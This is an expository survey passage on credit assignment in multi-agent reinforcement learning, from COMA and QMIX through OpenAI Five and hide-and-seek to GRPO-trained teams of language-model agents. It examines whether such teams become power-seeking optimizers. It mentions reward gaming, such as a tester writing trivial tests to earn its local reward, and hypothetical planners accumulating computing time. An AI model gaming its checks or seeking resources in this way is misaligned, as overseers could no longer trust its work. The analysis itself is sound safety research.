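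Foerster and colleagues avoid both costs with a method called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. They train a central *critic*, a network that estimates the team's future reward Q(s, a) for any joint action, and throw it away once training ends. Each member's update then uses an *advantage*:

Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

The sum runs over every action aᵢ′ that member i could have taken, weighted by how likely i was to take it, while everyone else's actions stay fixed. In the climbing game, suppose B plays middle and A chooses uniformly at random. Left, centre and right are then worth −30, 7 and 6 to A, with an average of −5.7, so their advantages are −24.3, 12.7 and 11.7. The update makes A much less likely to play left and raises the probability of centre slightly more than that of right.

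That leads away from the payoff of 11. COMA and difference rewards give each agent a clearer measure of what its action contributed, given what the others did, but they rank its actions exactly as the shared reward does, so at 7, A still loses 37 points by moving to left. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, and 7 is locally optimal. For the same reason, a precise measure of credit may correctly show that the weaker soccer player's shots currently hurt the team.

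A different family of methods splits up the estimate of value instead. Sunehag and colleagues' *value-decomposition network*, or VDN, assumes that the team's value is a sum:

Q_total ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) add up the agents' individual values, Qᵢ, and training fits the sum to the team's reward without any data on which agent earned what. Each agent then picks the action with the highest Qᵢ, and together these choices maximize the sum. In one maze, two agents had to fetch objects and carry them to a drop-off point. The network learned to divide the value between them sensibly, and agent 2's share jumped just before agent 2 made a delivery. VDN beat both separate and central learners across seven tasks. On the hardest fetching task, a lazy agent remained until the two agents shared weights, which gives each agent whatever the other has learned.

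Here, agent 2 learned to estimate something like "I am about to deliver". This is a useful part of the team's objective, and the method works partly because no agent has to estimate all of it.

A sum is a restrictive assumption. Rashid and colleagues give a game in which two agents earn 0 if both choose the first action, 8 if both choose the second and 1 if they differ. In any sum, the two matching cells would have to add up to the same total as the two mismatched ones, but 0 + 8 is not 1 + 1. Their own method, QMIX, requires only that the total never falls when one agent's value rises:

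∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A "mixing network" combines the agents' individual values, using weights that the full state of the world determines during training. Because none of these weights is negative, each agent's highest-valued action is also its part of the joint action that the network estimates to be best.

QMIX can represent the game with the 8, but not the climbing game. Under its condition, A must rank its actions in the same order whatever B does at that moment. In the climbing game, A's order from best to worst is left, right, centre if B plays top, and the reverse if B plays middle. The condition that gives QMIX its simple division of labour therefore excludes the kind of interdependence that makes a team hard to train.

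### Plain PPO, and what followed

A much simpler method worked about as well on the field's most popular benchmark, a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II in which each agent controls one unit. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is a standard single-agent algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave each agent the team reward and a critic that saw only that agent's observations. The agents shared network weights but had no method for dividing credit. Independent PPO beat QMIX on three of the hard maps and was competitive on several others. Without the limit on policy updates, it did badly on all six maps that the researchers checked.

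They inferred that those battles lack the traps found in certain matrix games, such as the climbing game. One possible reason is that the agents act in sequence over many steps, so a hard simultaneous choice is split into easier ones. They found that independent PPO can still fall into such traps in principle.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, judged the 2020 results worse than QMIX's overall. But with a more careful implementation, they reached a conclusion similar to the earlier work's on four sets of games. On one hard StarCraft map, QMIX won 9 percent of battles, independent PPO 84 percent, and PPO with a central critic up to 88 percent. The central critic mattered more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. With two players, both versions of PPO averaged about 24, but with five, the central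 version averaged 23.0 and the independent one 20.8.

Results depended heavily on implementation. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues quoted a win rate of 0 percent for centralized PPO on a StarCraft map called "corridor", while Yu and colleagues reported about 100 percent for it on the same map. Both used the same reward, so it is hard to predict from the reward alone how close a team will come to optimal.

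Success on these benchmarks also didn't show that the credit-assignment problem was solved. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards put two agents in a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn a further 1 if both doors open. The first agent must therefore drop the key after using it, but the second can't see whether anybody has dropped it. After training, agents using COMA, VDN, QMIX and both versions of PPO collected the joint reward less often than agents that acted at random. With COMA, VDN and QMIX, the agents almost stopped dropping the key. Showing the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. Plain policy-gradient agents began to succeed once they could see their own previous action, but the more specialized methods still failed.

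The rewards in this task are partly individual, so it isn't a pure test of a shared reward. But the cooperation required was simple, since the agents only had to put down a key they no longer needed.

### Swapping partners

When a trained team scores close to the maximum, each member may have learned the objective or only how to play its part with those particular teammates. The obvious test is to train several teams separately on the same reward and then swap members between them.

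In a game studied by Claus and Boutilier, two agents each choose one of two actions, earning 10 if they match and 0 if they don't. Every pair learned to coordinate, and about half the pairs settled on each action. If agent A from one run were paired with agent B from another, they would match only about half the time. Their average reward would drop from 10 to 5, even though neither agent had changed and each had played perfectly with its old partner.

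In Hanabi the drop is far larger. Players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only a few restricted hints, so a good team gives each hint extra meaning. One pair might use "this card is red" to mean "play it now", and another might use it to mean "keep it". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested agents that scored about 24 out of 25 with their training partners but under 3 with agents from separate runs of the same training method.

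*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in a game based on Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and must deliver soup. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together, but when paired with a model that imitated human players, they did much worse than agents trained for such a partner. The same pattern appeared with real people, but it was weaker.

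These agents may have learned the objective even though they play badly with new partners. Two expert bridge players who have agreed on no bidding system will also misunderstand each other, though both want to win. A better test is whether the agents adapt over the next twenty games. A player pursuing the score will notice that hints are being misunderstood and try to work out what its partner's hints mean. An agent with fixed weights that starts each game with an empty memory can't do this, whatever it learned in training. The partner-swap results therefore show that these agents' skill depended on particular conventions, and they give no sign that the agents could pursue the score without them.

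They are weaker evidence about the original team. If its members stay the same, the team may keep scoring 24 across many unfamiliar card deals. The goal-directedness would then belong to that combination of agents, and replacing the coder with a separately trained, more capable one could break it.

Hu and colleagues' *other-play* tries to remove conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. During training, it randomly relabels things that are equivalent under the rules, such as the colours in Hanabi, for one of the partners, so that a private code based on particular colours stops working. In their simplest example, two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1, except for one lever where the reward is 0.9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1, but players from different pairs will match only one time in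 nine and earn 0.11 on average. Players trained with other-play all choose the 0.9 lever, so they reliably earn 0.9 together. In Hanabi, other-play raised the score with separately trained partners from under 3 to about 15. It can't help with conventions that don't rest on a symmetry, and the designer has to know the symmetries in advance.

The lever game also shows that the policy that scores best in training can do poorly on the same score with strangers. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in which agents trained on a modified objective did better on the original one when they met unseen partners. These agents started with separate incentives rather than one shared reward, and the paper claims the effect for only one setting.

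Training with diverse partners is another remedy. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent with many separately trained partners, including copies saved early in training, when they were still unskilled. The resulting agent worked better with both new agents and people than agents trained only with themselves did. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept a single partner and instead varied the kitchen, generating a very large number of layouts. Their agents also cooperated better with unfamiliar partners, including people. A convention such as "I always take the left counter" doesn't work in a kitchen without a left counter, so the agents had to learn something closer to the task itself.

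## What did teams trained to play games learn to do together?

Hanabi and Overcooked are small games. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI and DeepMind trained teams on much larger ones, and three of these systems differed a lot in what the members shared:

| | OpenAI Five | Hide-and-seek | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 5 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Reward | Mix of own and team reward | One team reward | Each agent's own, selected for team wins |
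| Weights | Shared | Shared in the main runs | Separate |
| Observations | Nearly identical | Separate | Separate |
| Critic | Part of the shared network | Saw the full state during training | Each agent's own |
| Training | 10 months | Over 380 million episodes | About 450,000 games |

Researchers can test whether such a team pursues a goal or consists of policies that happen to fit together by replacing or disabling a member, changing the rules, or bringing in unfamiliar opponents. A high score alone can't distinguish the two. A goal-directed team should compensate, for example by having one member take over another's job, while policies that merely fit each other should fail, as separately trained Hanabi players do when paired. The test is much weaker if the disturbance already occurred in training, because the team may have learned a specific response to it.

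### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" gather gold, fight, and try to destroy a building in the enemy's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that controlled all five heroes on a team. Because a game takes about 20,000 decisions per hero, OpenAI rewarded intermediate events as well as winning. Some rewards went to every hero on the team, such as 5 for a win, while others went only to the hero involved, such as 0.006 per unit of gold and −1 for dying.

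A coefficient τ, which OpenAI called "team spirit", then mixed hero i's own reward ρᵢ with the average ρ̄ of all five:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

When team spirit (τ) is 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and when it is 1, all five receive a shared team reward. The five rewards add up to the same total at any τ, so team spirit changes only how that total is divided among the heroes.

Suppose a hero dies holding off the enemy while a teammate collects 300 gold. The death scores −1 and the gold scores +1.8, so the team average rises by 0.16. Counting only these two events, the dying hero receives −0.65 at τ = 0.3, −0.07 at τ = 0.8 and +0.16 at τ = 1. The sacrifice helps the team at any τ, but the dying hero's reward is positive only when τ is above about 0.86.

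OpenAI raised τ, which sets how much of the reward teammates share, from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. It started low to reduce the noise from teammates' rewards while each hero learned to fight. A second system, Rerun, trained from scratch on the final version of the game and only went from 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.8, a hero's own events still count 2.25 times as much as a teammate's. Rerun won over 98 percent of its games against the original, so a very strong team didn't need a fully shared reward.

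Copies of one network, with about 159 million weights, controlled the five heroes. Each copy had its own memory and an input that identified its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see, so the copies received almost the same observations, and the network also passed part of each copy's processed input to the others. *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (The Register, 2018) reported that the bots hardly communicated, but copies with the same weights and nearly the same observations have little information to exchange. This setup is close to the case in which agents share all their information and one agent can replace the team.

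The system learned by playing 80 percent of its games against its own latest version and 20 percent against older ones. In April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI counted a game as a win if the human players abandoned it, but the rate is still 99 percent without those games.

The team concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human players do, but moved heroes around the map far more often than human players do. It forced large group fights when it was ahead and avoided them when it was behind. Berner and colleagues also trained small networks to predict, from each hero's memory, whether that hero would soon help to destroy a particular building. In a game against OG, all five predictions sometimes rose before a joint attack. At other times one or two stayed low, and those heroes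 were busy elsewhere. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) reports signs of planning towards subgoals minutes before the heroes carried them out.

This is some evidence for the mechanism claim, which requires a search inside the team. But a hero that habitually attacks after collecting enough gold would also have information about the coming attack in its memory, even if it never compared options.

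People could also control some of the team's heroes in a cooperative mode. The commentator Sheever, whose account OpenAI published, said an AI teammate "gave his life for me". The reward makes such a sacrifice plausible, but heroes die for many reasons and this is one player's impression. Other testers said they felt supported by their AI teammates. The team could evidently play with an unfamiliar teammate, though we can't tell from these impressions how much worse it played.

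Disabling a hero is harder to use as a test here because the team practised with missing members in every training game. Dead heroes are out of play until they return. Berner and colleagues report no experiment that removes a hero for a whole game.

The rules of Dota 2 changed several times during the project, but OpenAI kept training the network after each change, so these changes are little evidence of how a finished team would cope with new rules. The old policy often played well enough for training to continue smoothly. But the network's skill fell when OpenAI let it, instead of a script, decide when to pay for a dead hero's immediate return. The heroes misused the option at first, and the network then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. OpenAI had to introduce the option gradually.

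The results against people are much better evidence of goal-directedness. The system trained only against versions of itself, yet it beat nearly every human team it played. The assumption that it would do what wins at Dota 2 predicts those results well, although 29 public teams found ways to beat it.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used a much simpler reward. Hiders and seekers move around a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, every hider receives 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also lose 10 for going too far outside the play area. The seekers can't move for the first 40 percent of each episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

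Agents can grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The reward mentions none of these objects, but the agents learned to use them in six stages:

1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to climb into the shelters.
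4. Ten million episodes later, the hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers used a locked ramp to get on top of a box and "surfed" it to the shelter, because the simulation let agents move a box they were standing on.
6. The hiders locked every box they could before building.

The hiders also divided the work, and often each brought its own box to the building site. While defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. The number of locked boxes grew much more slowly than team size, partly because there were only three to nine boxes to lock.

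These teams came closest to power-seeking when the hiders took control of the ramps and boxes. The hiders kept useful objects away from their opponents even though no part of the reward referred to objects, and each hider's own actions were as ordinary as moving a ramp. But they learned to lock away the ramps only after the seekers had learned to climb them, and to lock all the boxes only after the seekers had learned to surf on them. Nothing suggests that the hiders collected objects because objects are useful in general.

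Each countermeasure also took millions of episodes to appear. Training found it by changing the weights, so the sequence shows how well training adapts rather than how well a finished team adapts. If hiders removed the ramps in the same game in which they first saw a seeker climb one, that would be much better evidence of a goal-directed team.

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents had learned by resetting the last layer of their network and training them on five new tasks, none of which removed or replaced a teammate. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks than agents with no earlier training. On a fourth, which rewarded an agent for building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained agents, even though they had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too closely tied to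 the original game to be easily reused. These results make it less likely that the agents had a general ability to plan with boxes, though the hiders may still have been trying to hide.

### Capture the Flag

A third system, trained to play Capture the Flag, had rewards at two levels. In this game, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their starting area. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents trained together. Each agent saw only its own screen and learned separately, and each game drew new teammates and opponents from the population.

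The game has 13 scoring events, such as "I picked up the flag" and "opponents captured the flag". Every agent p had its own table w_p, which gave each event a value. At the inner level, reinforcement learning adjusted the agent's weights to raise the total value of its events:

J_inner = E[Σₜ γᵗ w_p(ρₚₜ)]

Here ρₚₜ is the event agent p registers at step t, and γ = 0.99 makes later events count slightly less. At the outer level, the target was the probability that the agent's team wins:

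J_outer = P(the team of agent p wins)

From time to time, the program estimated whether a team of copies of one agent would beat a team of copies of another. If one agent was clearly worse, the program replaced it with a copy of the better agent and randomly changed some of the values in the copy's table.

Early in training, agents received a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging and the penalty for an enemy capture doubled. Agents then spent more time defending their own base. A simpler agent rewarded only for the outcome of the game learned nothing.

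The single-target claim is therefore true only of the outer level, since each agent learned from its own table. There was also no fixed team that could have become an optimizer. Selection favoured agents that helped whatever team they joined, which discourages the private conventions that ruined Hanabi scores. The agents did keep track of their partners. In one agent, a single neuron was active exactly when the agent's teammate held the flag.

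Jaderberg and colleagues ran more of the relevant tests than the other two groups:

- **New teammates.** Agents played alongside people they had never met, on new maps. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then in just 5 percent of games. The agents also coped with team sizes from one to four, although they had trained only in pairs.
- **Changed rules.** In a version without opponents, pairs of agents scored 37 flags per match without further training. Agents trained for that version scored 44, and the game's scripted bots scored 14.
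- **Impaired members.** The agents' tags succeeded 80 percent of the time, against 48 percent for people. Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. They won less often, but still more often than people did.
- **Unfamiliar opponents.** Pairs of people captured 16 fewer flags per game, on average, than pairs of agents. Two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, did better. When every game had a new map, they won 25 percent of games and drew 6 percent.

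The same two testers also played on one complicated map that never changed. After six hours of practice they won consistently, because they had drawn the agents' preferred routes and planned their own captures to avoid them. On that map, the testers predicted the agents better from their habits than they could have by assuming that the agents would do whatever wins. On new maps, where they had no routes to study, the assumption that the agents were trying to win worked better. (The agents' weights were fixed, so unlike the testers they couldn't improve with practice.)

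If these agents pursue winning, they probably do so individually. An agent that plays well with almost any partner has probably learned much of what winning requires, so a team of two looks more like two agents with similar goals than one optimizer spanning both. None of these tests measured whether an agent takes over its partner's role when the partner plays badly. Measuring that would give more direct evidence about the team.

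### AlphaStar and the number of networks

Engineers can design either a team of agents or a single agent to play the same game. In the StarCraft II battles used as a benchmark for teams, a separate agent controlled each unit, while DeepMind's AlphaStar used one network to command all of a player's units in the full game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players.

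DeepMind trained one such agent for each of the game's three races. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes how each agent first learned from human games and then played in a league. Some members of the league, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, much as the two games testers had done in Capture the Flag. The main agents then trained against the exploiters.

AlphaStar's units have no policies of their own, so it is a single decision-maker by construction. That doesn't show whether its policy is close to optimal or whether it is goal-directed. A single network can also have habits that an opponent can exploit, so AlphaStar's training league included "exploiters", agents trained to find such weaknesses.

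The number of networks seems to matter less than what they share. Baker and colleagues repeated hide-and-seek with separate weights for every agent, and all six stages still appeared, though they took more episodes. OpenAI Five, with five copies of one network and nearly identical observations, was closer to AlphaStar than to the Capture the Flag teams. Separate networks make some tests easier, because an experimenter can replace one Capture the Flag agent and watch what the other does. With AlphaStar, the experimenter can only remove a unit, which also happens in ordinary games.

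## How are teams of language-model agents trained on one result?

Engineers who train a team of language models also have to decide what its members share, but their agents start with far more ability than the hiders and seekers did. A planner, coder and tester built on language models can write programs and discuss faults before joint training begins, and the training mostly changes how they use those abilities together. Many published methods adapt group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that developers first used on single language models.

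### One training step

For the coding team, a training step would go like this:

1. The engineers' training software gives the team one task and runs the whole team on it several times, say eight. Each run is an *episode*. The episodes differ because language models choose their words partly at random.
2. The software gives each episode its reward R of 1 or 0.
3. It compares each reward with the average of the eight.
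4. It adjusts the weights so that what the agents wrote in above-average episodes becomes more likely and what they wrote in below-average episodes becomes less likely.

The comparison gives each episode j a *group-relative advantage*:

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose six of the eight programs pass. Then μ = 0.75 and σ = √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43, so each passing episode has an advantage of 0.25/0.43 = +0.58 and each failing one has −0.75/0.43 = −1.73. The rarer result has the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the team learns nothing from that task.

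Unlike COMA and PPO, GRPO doesn't need a critic, because it compares each episode with the others on the same task. That saves training another large model. But it divides credit crudely, because it applies the same advantage to everything that every agent wrote in the episode. If the tester reports a fault that isn't there and the program passes anyway, the update makes that false report more likely. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained teams this way, running eight episodes per problem and giving every role the outcome reward. Wrong and unfinished answers regularly earned a reward because the rest of the team had succeeded.

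GRPO also shifts the target slightly away from the pass rate J, though there is still a single target. Subtracting μ doesn't change the average direction of the update, but dividing by σ changes how much each task counts. If the team passes a task with probability p, then in large groups the update follows ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. By that measure, a team that passes one task every time and another 79 percent of the time scores higher than a team that passes both 90 percent of the time, even though the first team's average pass rate is lower.

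### Training everyone or only the planner

Engineers can leave most of the team out of the training. The company Moonshot trained the main agent of its Kimi K2.5 model to create worker agents and hand out tasks, while the workers' weights stayed fixed. Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for freezing them: it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a result, and training everyone at once can be unstable. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey, describes the reward as a sum:

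R = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

The first term scores performance on the task. The second rewards running workers in parallel, since a planner may otherwise stop creating workers and do everything itself. The third discourages workers that only make the work look parallel. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, leaving only the task score. It reported teams of up to 100 workers and 1,500 coordinated steps.

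Mathematically, frozen workers are part of the planner's environment, so this is single-agent reinforcement learning however many workers there are. If such a team learned to accumulate computing time during this training, the habit would be in the planner's weights, so the planner itself would seek power.

The planner can learn to avoid the workers' weaknesses but can't correct them. And if the developer later uses the trained model for both jobs, the planner will direct workers it never trained with. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) avoids this by updating the main agent and its subagents together.

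### One set of weights or several

When engineers train every member, they can use one model for all the roles or a separate one for each. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) uses a single model in five roles, which differ only in their instructions. Five separate models with billions of weights each would take five times the memory. The paper also cites earlier work on cooperative agents in which sharing weights made learning faster and more stable. *UnityMAS-O* (2026) adds an intermediate option, in which only related roles share a model, and notes that full separation allows the most specialization.

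*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and shared weights on teams of two agents. With a model of 1.7 billion weights, a coder and tester solved 24.0 percent of the problems in a coding benchmark when they had separate weights and 20.9 percent when they shared them. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, shared weights did better, at 39.6 percent against 35.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two mathematics roles overlap, so the agent that uses tools benefits from the practice of the one that only reasons. But with a model of 8 billion weights, separate weights did better on another mathematics test, 57 percent to 50, so the roles don't fully explain the results.

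Zeng and colleagues found a less obvious cost of sharing. They trained three kinds of team:

- In the *revision loop*, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back.
- In the *voting team*, three voters answer independently and an aggregator produces the final answer.
- In the *planning team*, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

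The training averaged the update over the words of each output, so an aggregator's short reply counted as much as a voter's solution of several thousand words. When both roles used the same weights, the aggregator's replies accounted for a disproportionately large part of each update on mathematics problems, and the voters learned slowly. Making longer outputs count more largely removed the delay.

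Teams with separate weights learned faster and usually reached a higher peak, but several then got worse. The three voters shared one set of weights, which received three updates for each update to the aggregator, and their answers became increasingly erratic. Combining the three updates into one delayed the decline. The length of an aggregator's reply and the number of updates per step both affected what the team learned, although neither appears in the reward.

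### One advantage or one per agent

A shared advantage can also be misleading when agents take part in different episodes. Suppose the coder calls the tester only when a program looks doubtful. The tester then takes part in four of the eight episodes, including both failures, and its advantages are +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 and −1.73. They average −0.58 only because the coder calls the tester for harder cases.

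Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, instead compare each agent only with the episodes in which it acted:

Aⱼₖ = (Rⱼ − μₖ) / σₖ

The averages μₖ and σₖ cover the steps at which agent k was active. If the tester acts once in each of its four episodes, both are 0.5, so its advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The reward R is the same as before. Feng and colleagues show that, apart from a correction they expect to be small, the shared version multiplies the average squared size of agent k's update by

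(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ².

For the tester, this ratio is (0.25 + 0.0625)/0.1875, or about 1.7. It can grow much larger when an agent's episodes are unlike the rest. Feng and colleagues observed spikes in update size, and using per-agent advantages largely removed the spikes.

The remedy, per-agent scaling, slightly weakens the policy-gradient identity, under which the agents' updates add up to the gradient of one number. The tester may now give more weight to one task while the coder gives more to another, so the updates may not add up to the gradient of any single number.

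Feng and colleagues tested the method on a solver and verifier for mathematics, and on a team of three that answers questions by searching documents. These are the average accuracies, in percent, with model sizes in billions of weights:

| Task and model size | One agent trained alone | Shared weights, one advantage | Shared weights, per-agent advantages | Separate weights, one advantage | Separate weights, per-agent advantages |
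|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8 | 56.6 | 57.8 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3 | 32.5 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7 | 42.1 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 28.0 | 43.8 |

The team that scored 28.0 had stopped searching. Its verifier decides whether the team needs more evidence and calls the search agent when it does, but during training the verifier learned never to make that call. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the oversized updates. The search agent was idle because of a teammate, unlike the soccer player, a lazy agent that itself learned not to shoot. The team with the per-agent correction scored 43.8 with the same roles and reward, so the first team ended at least 15.8 points below the best joint policy available to it.

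### Adding rewards for each role

Engineers can also give each agent a reward for its own job. Zhao and colleagues use

rᵢ = α r_team + r_local,ᵢ

with α = 1, a value they did not tune. For a coder and tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward is its own program's pass rate, which is nearly the same thing. The tester's local reward is the share of its tests that a known correct program passes. If the coder's program passes 60 percent of the trusted tests and the correct program passes 90 percent of the tester's tests, the coder receives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the tester 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5.

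This protects the tester from blame for a bad program, but it also lets the tester earn the full local reward by writing trivial tests that catch nothing, since a correct program passes them all. Only the team reward discourages such tests.

The effect of the team reward also depends on which messages the training compares. After the first exchange, two episodes contain different conversations, so comparing the tester's messages across them is unfair. Zhao and colleagues therefore sample four candidate messages from the agent at the same point in the conversation, score each one, compute advantages among the four, and continue with the best. If the coder's program has the same pass rate whichever message the tester writes, the team reward is equal for all four and cancels out. The tester's update then depends only on its local reward, even though α is 1.

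Other methods reward individual messages. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team must find the option with the highest total. Each message is scored by how much it raises the probability that each teammate should assign to the right option. A true statement that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two teammates scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit for each, or two bits in all. Invented ratings are penalized, and every statement carries a small deduction to discourage repetition, because, according to Zhang, planners can learn to send extra messages when each one can earn a reward.

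On seven unfamiliar tasks, the resulting models had a higher combined score than models trained in the same game on the team's outcome alone. *From Delegation to Coordination* uses a judge that credits a subagent for accurate, useful evidence even if the team's final answer is wrong. When the judge is unsure, the subagent learns from the team's result as usual.

With local rewards, the coder and the tester are each trained to increase their own reward, and these rewards are aligned only to the extent that the engineers designed them to be. For such teams, the first premise of the power-seeking argument, that one metric shapes the whole team, is only partly true.

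### When joint training helped

Zhao and colleagues trained two agents to solve route-planning problems on a 10-by-10 grid. One agent writes and runs code, and the other checks the output and chooses the moves. When the researchers trained the agents separately and then combined them, the team solved 16 percent of the problems. It solved 96 percent when they trained the agents together.

But plain GRPO left some of Zhao and colleagues' teams less accurate than they were before training. With the larger model, accuracy fell on all six coding and mathematics benchmarks, including from 17.6 to 10.3 percent on one set of programming contests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unfair comparisons between different conversations. Their own method improved on the untrained team on all six benchmarks.

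Zeng and colleagues compared jointly trained teams with a strong baseline that most work on team training leaves out. They trained one model to solve problems alone, then copied it into every role of a team without any joint training. In the voting and planning teams, the copies did at least as well as the jointly trained agents. On mathematics with a 4-billion-weight model, the voting team scored about 71 percent with solo-trained copies, about 68 percent with joint training and separate weights, and about 59 percent with joint training and shared weights.

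The team with shared weights could have used the solo model's weights in every role and scored 11.6 points higher, but joint training did not find that policy. In the notation of the optimality claim, ε was at least 0.116. The gap might shrink with longer training, since that team learned slowly. Zeng and colleagues also trained each team only once, using models with at most 4 billion weights and no tools. Still, finding the better policy did not require searching an enormous space.

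Only the revision loop with separate weights beat the copies. It did so on mathematics at every model size and on coding at the two smaller sizes. With a 1.7-billion-weight model, the loop's accuracy on mathematics rose from 28.7 to 57.6 percent, while the solo-trained model reached 49.9 percent with a single answer. Zeng and colleagues conclude that joint training can help when roles respond to each other over several turns. That fits the route-planning team, whose agents also take turns. The three voters have little to coordinate because they never see each other's work.

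Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They prove bounds on the number of training examples needed and find that specialized agents have the clearest advantage over one general agent when their subtasks are independent. In that case, the number of examples needed depends on the hardest subtask, whereas the difficulties of dependent subtasks accumulate. But their theory assumes that the reward averages separate rewards for each part of the work, and it concerns how quickly agents learn. Zeng and colleagues gave a single reward for the final answer and measured how well the teams eventually performed.

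### How common each design is

No one has published a count of how developers train their agent teams. Zhang says the most common design in practice is a trained planner with frozen workers, but bases this on a hand-picked collection of 84 works up to May 2026. Of the 51 that Zhang assigns to a type of reward, 15 use a mixture and 10 use only a shared team reward. These numbers may not be representative of the field.

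Later research uses several designs. Chen and colleagues use one model for every agent, *From Delegation to Coordination* trains the main agent and subagents together, and *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses feedback from subagents to improve the agent that directs them. *AgentJet* (2026) lets researchers switch between shared and separate weights without rebuilding the task. Among the commercial systems in Zhang's collection, only Kimi K2.5 has a public account of reinforcement learning for its planner. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also run several agents in parallel, but neither company has disclosed whether it trains them to work as a team.

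### Does each member stay narrow?

The power-seeking argument depends on every member doing a narrow job. When the members share weights, one model plans, codes and tests, and only its instructions are narrow. An engineer who finds no power-seeking in any of the three roles has therefore checked the same model each time. An update that changes how the model tests also changes the weights it plans with, and if the model learns as a planner to ask for generous computing budgets, it may do the same as a coder.

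Training a team on one task can also change how its models behave on others. Chen and colleagues taught their models to collaborate using only the game with tables of ratings, but the models then shared more of their private information in unfamiliar tasks written in ordinary language. This is evidence against the idea that training on a narrow job produces a narrow agent.

Frozen workers are also general models, but their planner limits what they can do. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, for example, the planner gives each new subagent a goal, some context, a set of tools and a budget. The planner has the broadest job in the team, since it sees the whole task and decides what the other agents will do.

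Separate weights better fit the argument's premise that the members are narrow. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the roles of the two agents in their route-planning team, the success rate fell from 96 percent to 6 percent. Each agent had specialized, though the test doesn't show how much general ability either had lost. Local rewards should increase this specialization, but they also give the agents different targets. Among these designs, a team with separate weights and one shared reward is the clearest match for the argument, which requires both narrow members and a single metric.

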